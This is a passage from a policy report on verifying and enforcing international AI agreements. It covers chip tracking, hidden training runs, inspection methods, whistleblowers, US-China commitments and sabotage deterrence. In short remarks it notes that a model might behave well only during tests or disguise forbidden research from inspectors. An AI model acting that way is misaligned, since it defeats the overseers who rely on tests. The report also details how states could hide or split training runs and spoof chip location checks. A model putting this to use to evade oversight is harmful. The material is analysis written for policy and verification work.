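The pattern probably reflects wider changes in diplomacy as well as caution about AI. Maas and Villalobos note that states now prefer to stretch existing rules and institutions rather than create new ones, and that the United States has moved towards non-binding agreements. The UN bodies fit that trend, since no country had to give up authority to create them.

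They could still be useful above the higher capability threshold if companies gave the scientific panel enough evidence to recognise when a developer had crossed it, but they could do little about that developer. The European Commission can demand the weights of a model sold in Europe and send experts to test it, while no worldwide body can require a developer to grant access.

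## Could inspectors check that developers and states comply?

If a treaty did give an international agency the right to enter a developer's buildings, its inspectors would have to check that each party was keeping the agreement, which is called verification. They would need to find out where the AI chips are, what the chips are computing, and whether the model running on them is the one the developer declared.

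*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, separates two tasks. Inspectors must check that declared computing was what its owner said, and rule out undeclared computing. A company that wants to sell its model has some reason to help with the first task. The second is harder, because a state that has decided to cheat will not show inspectors the building where it does its undeclared computing.

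### Finding the chips

Inspectors could start at the factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the high-speed memory that goes with them, and ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that governments could already track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and could halt production if tracking failed. They considered only whether this is technically possible, not the legal and commercial obstacles.

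Millions of chips have already left the factories. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips each. But Epoch AI matched just 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it was looking only for large sites.

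Paper records can be wrong too. In 2024, the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. American agents and Singapore police made on-site checks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Two years later, the case had become a criminal investigation, and Malaysia and Singapore were still looking into where some servers had gone. Megaspeed maintained that it had followed export law.

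A chip could instead report its own location by exchanging signals with servers in known places, which time its replies. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's signal must come from within about 1,000 km. A smuggler could make the chip seem farther from a server by delaying its replies, but could not make it seem closer, because the replies cannot be sped up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that the weak point is the secret key with which each chip signs its replies. Someone who extracted the key could have another computer answer from where the chip is supposed to be.

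In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to know where their advanced chips are. The bill would accept inspections, sworn statements or location signals, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that they could comply. In late November 2026, Nvidia said it would make some foreign cloud providers use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Congress was still considering the bill on 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

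Inspectors cannot tell who is using a chip from its location, because a company in Shenzhen can train a model over the internet on chips in Malaysia. An American rule of November 2026 therefore requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China and some other countries to identify their end users.

### Hiding a large training run

Inspectors who cannot trace a chip have to look for the building it is in. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment. About 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip researchers use as a unit of cluster size) fit in a building of 2,000 square metres but draw about 10 megawatts. Buildings that small rarely have large cooling towers, so one that does stands out in satellite images. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and the whole installation for 100 chips fits in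 a 12-metre container.

The table shows how long a run would take if each chip could perform 10^15 operations per second and the developer used 40% of that capacity.

| H100-class chips | Power draw | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 3 days | Yes, unless the owner disguises it very well |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 290 days | 29 days | Probably, unless the owner disguises it |
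| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 290 days | Unlikely |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 8 years | No |

A state that wanted to hide a 10^26 FLOP run could draw 100 MW for a month or 10 MW for almost ten months. The slower run would be easier to hide because its data centre could pass for an ordinary one. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. But the slower run would also give intelligence agencies and disloyal employees more time to expose it.

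A run of 10^25 FLOP is much easier to hide than one of 10^26, because 10,000 chips can finish it in a month. The compute needed to match the capability of a 10^26 run will also fall. If training efficiency triples every year, 10,000 chips could do it in about 32 days two years from now, instead of 290 days today.

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, although one at the upper end would be hard to hide. Their estimate that satellites can reliably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

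#### Splitting the run

A developer can also divide a run among several sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would draw 5 MW apiece, below the level at which satellites can reliably detect them. If they trained together without losing efficiency, they would finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days. If coordinating over long distances halved their efficiency, they would need 58 days, far less than one site with 10,000 chips would need.

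This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for data centres. A complete registry would show that someone owned 100,000 chips, even if the chips were spread across many buildings. But if a state had kept old chips off the registry, inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

### Checking what the chips are doing

At a declared site, inspectors could begin almost immediately by counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none were removed. They would then need an account of how the owner had used the chips.

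A site with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days available over 90 days. A 10^26 FLOP run takes about 2.9 million of them. If inspectors confirmed what the chips were doing for just over 68% of those chip-days, too few would remain for a secret run of that size. To rule out a 10^25 FLOP run, they would have to confirm about 97%.

Inspectors can check a developer's account of a training run without repeating all the computation. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data used between them. Inspectors can choose some intervals at random, repeat the computation from the saved copy at the start of each, and see whether they arrive at the next copy. If the developer has falsified a fraction *f* of the intervals and inspectors re-run *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false interval is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 5% are false, 60 re-runs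 give a 95% chance. For a run with 10,000 intervals, that would take only 0.6% of the original computing.

Re-running the computations in a developer's records catches a developer that lies about its work, but it cannot reveal work missing from those records. It also needs a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The same calculation can give slightly different results each time, so inspectors would have to tolerate small differences without letting a cheat exploit them.

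Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, can help inspectors find the missing work by letting them compare that data with the developer's records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture this traffic without relying on a processor that both sides have to trust. Power meters provide another check, since a supposedly idle chip should not draw full power. But power use alone probably cannot distinguish permitted work from forbidden training if the owner tries to disguise the training.

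Security features inside the chip could give the most complete record, but rival states would find them hard to trust. China would have to believe that an American company had built the feature honestly, and the United States would need confidence that Chinese engineers could not break it. Owners might also have to replace older chips that lack adequate security.

#### Is it the declared model?

A developer could show inspectors a safe model and run a different one. To prevent this, the inspectors could calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights of the model they inspect, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one weight. The chip would later calculate the fingerprint of the model it was running, and the two fingerprints would have to match.

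Confidential computing, a security feature of recent Nvidia chips, lets one party run an agreed program on another's private data and see only the result. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated a version with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, each of which had data it did not want to reveal. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) says he thinks companies and regulators could use this approach at scale today for commercial models. He would not rely on it against the United States or China, because its designers did not build it to withstand attacks by great powers.

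A matching fingerprint proves only that inspectors tested the right model. A model that behaved well only during tests would still mislead them.

### People who might talk

People working on a secret project may reveal it, whatever the size of the building. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) recounts how Iranian whistleblowers exposed their country's hidden nuclear programme and international inspectors then confirmed the violation.

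*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, with an official from each researcher's country overseeing to prevent abuse.

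The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know. If each person has an independent 1% chance of exposing a project in a given year, a team of 200 has about an 87% chance of being exposed that year, and a team of 20 has about an 18% chance. A government could lower both figures by threatening its researchers' families.

A tip is useful only if inspectors can act on it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and that state cannot refuse. No country has requested one. Inspectors can start an inspection within 12 hours of giving notice. Twelve hours is too short to remove 10,000 chips and their cooling equipment, but long enough to delete a model.

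### Which methods work now?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection, power monitoring and trade-data analysis as ready to use now. Meters that count operations inside a chip and cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model still need research. The other technical reviews reach mostly the same conclusions.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | Ready in 2026? |
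|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and trade records | New chips that leave the legal supply chain | Older untraced chips and false paperwork | Yes, if governments require it |
| Location signals | Chips that have moved | The user, and chips with stolen keys | Partly; Nvidia has a version |
| Satellites and power data | Sites above about 10 MW | Small, split or disguised sites | Yes |
| On-site inspection | Undeclared chips at a known site | Unknown sites | Yes |
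| Network taps and re-running | False accounts of declared computing | Chips outside the monitored network | No, pilots only |
| Security features in chips | Which program or model a chip ran | Older chips and attacks by skilled states | For commercial use, not between rival powers |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size | Small, loyal or frightened teams | Yes |

The inspection methods that work today are best at finding large sites and people willing to talk. Methods that could show exactly what a chip computed are mostly still in development.

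### What gets harder when AI does the research

Above the higher capability threshold, progress in AI could happen in places that inspectors would have trouble finding. Scher reports that about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s draw roughly as much power as a home car charger and would perform 10^21 operations, the size of a typical small project, in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size.

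Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and some of the most valuable advances help only at large scale, so researchers need bigger clusters to find out which ideas work. Scher would therefore have inspectors review the code of every large run at monitored sites for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory could still make discoveries, but it could not use them on the largest clusters without risking detection.

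Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes to the model's attempts at tasks, which look the same from outside as answers to customers. Inspectors could scan the model's inputs and outputs for signs of forbidden research, but a capable model might disguise the work.

Scher and Thiergart favour a physical limit that would not require inspectors to read anything. Owners would divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could still carry text, since a page is a few kilobytes, but training one model across several groups requires them to exchange updates to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, a full set of updates is 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days to send at one megabyte per second.

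The limit has two weaknesses. Researchers may find ways to compress the updates or exchange them less often, so Scher suggests that an agreement might also restrict research on decentralised training. A single group working alone could also use 128 chips at 40% utilisation to perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in a year, enough for 1,600 projects of the small size that Scher describes.

Published weights are the hardest problem to fix because nobody can recall them. If a published model could do AI research well, a secret project would need few chips to run it and hardly any human researchers, so whistleblowers would be much less useful. Scher considers restricting chips to approved models, but the nearest precedent, software meant to stop people copying films and music, has a poor record.

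#### Can overlapping methods make up for the gaps?

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But taps and sensors work only where someone has installed them, and old chips may lack suitable security features. For a hidden site full of old chips, only whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence would remain, and at the same 50% rate all three would miss the site 12.5% of the time.

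Hidden sites should become less of a problem once governments track new chips reliably. Inspectors would then search mainly for chips that existed when the agreement began, and those would gradually fail without legal replacements. However, better algorithms would make the surviving chips more useful.

A ban would also discourage many people who could evade it. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. Most researchers would probably obey such a law, and investors would not want to fund a crime. A government running its own secret project would be harder to deter.

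### How long would a working system take, and what would it cost?

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development. One of the more promising was a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Harack estimated in April 2026 that a robust system would take "a few years" of research, engineering and policymaking.

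*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering company Amodo, describes a pilot the company is building. The pilot combines network taps with re-running computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, operates a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves. Amodo's pilot is also small, since a rack holds dozens of chips and a frontier cluster may hold 100,000.

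Rival states would also have to trust the equipment. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers discuss how the two countries could develop it in ways that both trust. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people. At $200,000 per person per year, covering every data centre above 10 MW in Pilz and Heim's estimate would cost between about $0.3 billion and $1.3 billion a year. That probably overstates the cost for AI alone, since many of those sites train no AI models, though the number of large data centres has grown since 2023. For comparison, the chips in one 100,000-chip cluster cost about $3 billion at $30,000 each.

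Re-running 0.6% of that cluster's work would take about 600 chips, worth $18 million. Developing tamper-proof devices, fitting them to millions of chips and building data centres that rival states trust would cost much more, and a pilot on one rack is a poor guide to the total cost. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore have to begin with chip records, resident inspectors and informants, and set limits loose enough for those methods to check.

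## Would states join an agreement, and could it be enforced?

Chip records, inspectors and informants could expose many violations, but only governments can punish violators. No government has to admit inspectors unless it has agreed to. By December 2026, the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable AI models, had promised each other very little, and the history of arms control helps to explain why.

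### Why the Baruch Plan failed

For a few years after 1944, governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive, according to historical research that Hatz reviews. The physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt before anyone dropped an atomic bomb. In early 1946, advisers to the US State Department drew up a plan for an international atomic authority.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate, took a tougher version to the United Nations in June. He added swift punishment for violators, which no country would be able to veto. The United States would dispose of its atomic bombs only after the authority was working.

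The Soviet Union had no bomb yet, and under Baruch's timetable it would have had to admit foreign inspectors and give up its own bomb programme while the United States still had its bombs. Five days later, it proposed instead that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first and settle the details of inspection afterwards. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto, since the United States could usually count on a majority at the UN.

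Neither government did much to earn the other's trust. The US Navy tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific during the talks, and Congress passed a law against sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. Soviet spies had taken much of the bomb's design from the American programme. Stalin could expect a bomb within a few years, so he had little reason to accept inspectors. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

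An AI treaty would face the same problem over who goes first. Freezing capabilities immediately would preserve America's lead of 6 to 12 months, and China might see that much as Stalin saw Baruch's plan. If the treaty let China catch up first, the US Senate would probably reject it. The two countries could reduce the risk by taking small steps at the same time, such as each registering a tenth of its chips every month, but one country would still be ahead when the limits began.

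### Caught, but not always punished

Later agreements required less of states. Wasil points out that their inspectorates, the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), rely on the UN Security Council and individual governments to enforce their findings.

| Case | How it came to light | What happened next | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's secret uranium enrichment | Whistleblowers exposed it in 2002 | Sanctions, then a deal that the United States left in 2018 | Detection for years, then the deal itself |
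| Syria's secret reactor | Israel discovered it and bombed it in 2007 | The IAEA concluded in 2011 that it had very likely been a reactor | Detection |
| Syria's chemical attacks | Investigators traced them to the government | The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges; Russia blocked more | Mostly action |
| Russia's use of chemical weapons in Ukraine | The United States announced it in 2024 | American sanctions, but no OPCW investigation of Russia that year | Action |

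Iran's case shows that punishment can work for a while. Sanctions brought Iran to the negotiating table, and under a deal that took effect in 2016 it cut back its nuclear programme and accepted extensive inspections. The United States withdrew two years later, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the limits. Iran then began to exceed them. In June 2025, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Both countries attacked Iran again in 2026.

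Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it hid part of its programme. The OPCW's members punished Syria in 2021 for attacks on its own people, but Russia protected it from stronger penalties in the Security Council. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have belonged to the programme, compared with the 27 Assad had declared.

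The overall record is better than these failures suggest. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Even so, inspectors did badly at finding undeclared sites, and the response to what they found depended on the violator's allies. The United States and China would not need an ally's protection in the Security Council, because each can veto any measure against itself.

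### When does cheating pay?

Suppose a state gains *g* if it cheats undetected and loses *l* if others catch it. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating yields (1 − *p*)*g* − *pl* on average. The state is better off complying only if that figure is below zero, which happens when *p* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *l*).

| Gain from cheating unseen | Loss if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
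| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 100 | 40 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

If a secret AI project would bring only a modest commercial or military advantage, inspectors can deter cheating by catching one cheat in four. If a government expects the project to let it dominate every rival, inspectors would have to catch nearly every cheat. A heavier penalty would help, but in the last row it would have to be 25 times as large, and it is hard to think of a penalty short of war that would harm a great power that much.

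If whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence together had an 87.5% chance of exposing a hidden site, a penalty of 40 would deter a state from cheating if it stood to gain less than 280, but not if it stood to gain 1,000.

States also have to punish the violations that inspectors find. If inspectors catch 90% of violations but other states respond to only half of those, a state that cheats has a 45% chance of being punished, which is enough to deter cheating for gains of up to about 33. Even perfect detection would raise that limit only to 40 if states still responded to only half of the violations caught.

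A state that gained a decisive advantage might also be impossible to punish, so inspectors would have to catch its project before it finished. If they had a 10% chance of detecting the project each month, their cumulative chance would pass 20% in the third month but take 31 months to reach 96%. A secret project might take much less time than that if AI did most of the research.

All this depends on what governments believe about the prize, whether or not they are right. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead, according to *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). President Trump said in November that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for super intelligence, his preferred term, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Global Times,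 2026), which cites CBS News. A president who believes this assigns a very large value to *g*.

#### Fear of losing control

A government would value the prize less if it thought it might lose control of its own superintelligence. Let *c* be the chance of that, and suppose that losing control would be five times as bad as winning would be good. The expected gain is then 1,000(1 − *c*) − 5,000*c*. With a penalty of 40, the required chance of detection falls slowly at first and then very fast:

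| Chance of losing control | Expected gain from cheating unseen | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 96% |
| 10% | 400 | 91% |
| 15% | 100 | 71% |
| 17% | Less than zero | None |

Two governments that shared this fear could therefore make do with fairly weak inspections, provided each feared its own project. A government that worries only about its rival's carelessness has a reason to develop advanced AI first.

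Some people who build AI are trying to spread the fear of losing control of it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people. Trump has said, more mildly, that super intelligence "may be too super".

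### What the United States and China have agreed

American officials have repeatedly rejected global rules for AI while offering narrower cooperation. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would not accept central control of AI by international bodies. The day before, Trump had offered to lead work on an AI system to check compliance with the ban on biological weapons.

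A year later, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. But that same week, Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the two countries had just held their first dialogue on AI.

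The White House announced an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Xi Jinping's visit that week. It said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*). But the announcement gave no starting date for the channel. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the announcement also did not define which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to reveal.

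In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. California's law may not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, so Washington could still learn of a similar attack on a Chinese company from the news.

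Bessent described wider aims on 10 November, saying he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. On his return, Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

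| Commitment | In writing? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Yes, from September | A starting date, a definition of an incident and domestic reporting rules |
| Super Intelligence Dialogue | Yes, from September | Any power beyond discussion |
| Humans involved in military AI decisions | No | A definition of a major operation, and a way to check |
| Joint guardrails | No | Any published content |

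The military understanding is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also almost impossible to check, because an outsider who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer thought about it or just pressed a button when a machine prompted him to. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. But a state that delegated such decisions to AI might lose control of its own forces, so it may gain little by cheating.

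Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. He said China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any talks on AI harder. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

#### China's coalition

China presents itself as more cooperative than the United States. The state newspaper Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi has repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control and that he asked at Shenzhen for closer coordination on AI's safety risks, but he did not offer inspections of Chinese laboratories.

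China has also set up the World AI Cooperation Organization it had proposed. It launched the organisation in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 members, and membership has since grown to 37, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. China offers them a share in AI that American companies would otherwise dominate. This is a good way to win their support, but the organisation does not yet restrain anyone's AI development.

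China's most concrete demand is for chips. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. To China, an agreement on those terms would look much like the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy.

### The UN debates and the middle powers

Countries without a leading AI developer said much more at the UN in September. Twenty-two of them, led by Finland and Norway, adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing".

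At the Security Council the next day, Amodei suggested starting with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's promises, followed by a global alert system. The plan starts where *g* is small, because a biological weapon would do little to help a country win the AI race. It would also give inspectors practice before governments trusted them with harder tasks.

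Other speakers worried about who would control the technology. Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety measures must not become a way of denying technology to poorer countries. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said that when his company tried to defend itself with closed American models during the July attack, their safeguards blocked its requests. It used an open Chinese model instead, and strict limits on open models might have left it without any model it could use.

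Middle powers want access to chips and models, protection from accidents like the Medicare break-in, and good relations with both the United States and China. *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, describes how they have hedged. Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, has grown to 26 signatories since December 2025. Australia and Singapore signed its latest declaration in November, and within days both were discussing AI cooperation with Chinese leaders. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and China's organisation.

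Among these countries, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply machines, materials, memory and finished chips that no frontier developer can yet replace. Together they could threaten to cut off a violator, even a large one. But they depend on the United States for their defence and on China for much of their trade, so they will probably not threaten either country without the other's support.

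### What could states offer or threaten?

#### Chips

Control over advanced chips is the strongest leverage the United States has. Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies may buy, and they need a licence for it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 16 November, the Commerce Department tried to stop them from renting better chips abroad. Its rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures.

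Export controls slow China down with or without an agreement, but they enforce an agreement only if they depend on whether China complies. Suppose a violator stands to lose 40 if caught, of which 30 is access to advanced chips. If the United States withholds those chips anyway, the violator has only 10 left to lose. If a violation gains it 10 when undetected and nothing when caught, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 20% to 50%.

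Washington has not made such an offer. Trump told Fox News that the United States could sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. On those terms, China would get the chips without accepting any limits on AI.

The leverage from selling chips to China is also weakening. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is building its own chip industry, though he thinks that industry is many years behind. Trump admitted that if America does not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). An offer of chips in return for inspections would therefore be worth more to China now than in five years.

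China can retaliate too. It is the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%, according to International Energy Agency figures that The Standard cites. Any country that sanctioned China over AI would risk losing the gallium, graphite and rare earths its own factories use.

#### Markets and shared benefits

Aguirre wants every country to bar from its market any AI company that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Middle powers can do this without anyone's permission, but it would not affect a laboratory that sells nothing. Trump has also threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies, so a small country that barred one of those companies might face costly tariffs.

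Sharing AI's benefits gives a state something to lose if it breaks the agreement. *Chips for Peace*, a 2024 proposal that Hatz reviews, combines domestic regulation with wide sharing of AI's benefits, and its members would restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. The benefits should arrive in instalments, because a country that received ten years of computing power in advance would have no material reason to keep complying.

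After Shenzhen, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States. If he carries that out, countries that hoped to host their data centres will have one less reason to accept American rules.

#### Sanctions that nobody can veto

The Iran nuclear deal kept permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to shield a violator from UN sanctions. If a party complained of a serious violation, the UN's old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions came back.

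Russia and China refused to recognise the penalties. An AI agreement could still copy the method, with penalties that begin automatically unless its members vote to stop them. This would prevent any one country from blocking the penalties, but it could not make every country enforce them.

The Iran deal also shows that a state can keep to its limits and still lose its reward, as Iran did because a new American president disliked the deal. China would have to consider whether an American promise of chips would outlast the next election, and might insist on something a president could not easily take back, such as chips already delivered.

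### Deterrence by sabotage

If states cannot agree, they may try to stop each other by force. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, set out this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, a rival would sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage would deter every state from trying.

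The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on the project, then use hackers or insiders to quietly spoil its training runs. If that was not enough, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states are already in this position, whether or not they want to be, because data centres are easy to attack and no great power would accept permanent domination.

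The threat of sabotage by a rival lowers the gain from cheating, because a project that will be wrecked is worth little. It also doesn't require a signed treaty, inspectors or a Security Council vote.

#### Would a rival know when to act?

Progress towards superintelligence is harder to detect than a nuclear explosion because it is gradual and mostly happens inside companies. Even Anthropic and OpenAI struggle to measure how much AI is speeding up their own research. A rival state might notice dangerous progress too late, or attack a project that posed no special danger.

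False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a spy agency watches 100 large AI projects, of which 5 are dangerous. It correctly identifies 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average, it will flag 4.5 dangerous projects and 4.75 harmless ones. If its government attacked every flagged project, more than half of the attacks would hit harmless ones.

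Defenders of deterrence by sabotage answer that deterrence has never needed a perfectly clear line, because a government that is unsure where its rival's line lies has reason to stay well short of it. They would also make the line clearer by having states agree on what counts as a threatening project, perhaps one in which AI does all the research, and by using inspections to tell such projects from ordinary ones. The reply is sensible, but shared definitions and inspections would bring back much of the agreement that sabotage was supposed to replace.

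#### Would the sabotage work?

The best-known cyberattack on a weapons programme, the Stuxnet worm, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and later built many more. An AI developer could recover faster if it kept copies of its weights elsewhere. It could also split the project among several smaller sites, which would be harder to hit.

Sabotage can deter a project without ending it. If repeated attacks each delayed a developer by months, it would lose the lead that was its reason for starting the project. This deterrent works best while frontier training still depends on a few huge data centers.

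#### Could it start a war?

Bombing a data centre in California or Guizhou would be an attack on a nuclear power. A government might reasonably doubt that its rival would carry out such an attack, and the threat would then not deter it. If the rival did attack, the two countries could end up at war over an AI system that might never have worked.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to reduce this danger by building data centres far from cities and making the steps of escalation clear in advance. They also hope that cyberattacks would usually be enough. These measures would save lives in an attack, but they would do less to ease the pressure on both sides if AI research sped up sharply. The leader would want to finish before anyone could stop it, its rival would want to attack before it was too late, and each might have only weeks to check its information.

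Using force can also leave inspectors unable to verify compliance. After the 2025 bombing, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify where its most highly enriched uranium was. A state whose data centres had been attacked would probably move its next project somewhere harder to detect.

The threat of sabotage probably makes governments more cautious about an open race for superintelligence. The threat would be safer if governments also had a working incident channel and some agreed inspections, because a worried government could try those before attacking.

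## Should governments build the most capable systems together?

Governments that fear each other's AI projects could merge them instead of inspecting or sabotaging them. Several governments would then own the laboratory that builds the most capable systems. Most versions of this proposal would also restrict frontier training everywhere else.

The argument for governments owning the frontier project together is that regulating several rival companies may stop working above the higher capability threshold. A regulator mainly sees what each company shows it, and a company that stops for safety reasons may fall behind the others. An owner without close rivals could read every record and pause for months without losing its lead. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) adds that audits after training may come too late, because a system could gain dangerous abilities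 during training. It proposes constant oversight by people who can stop the run.

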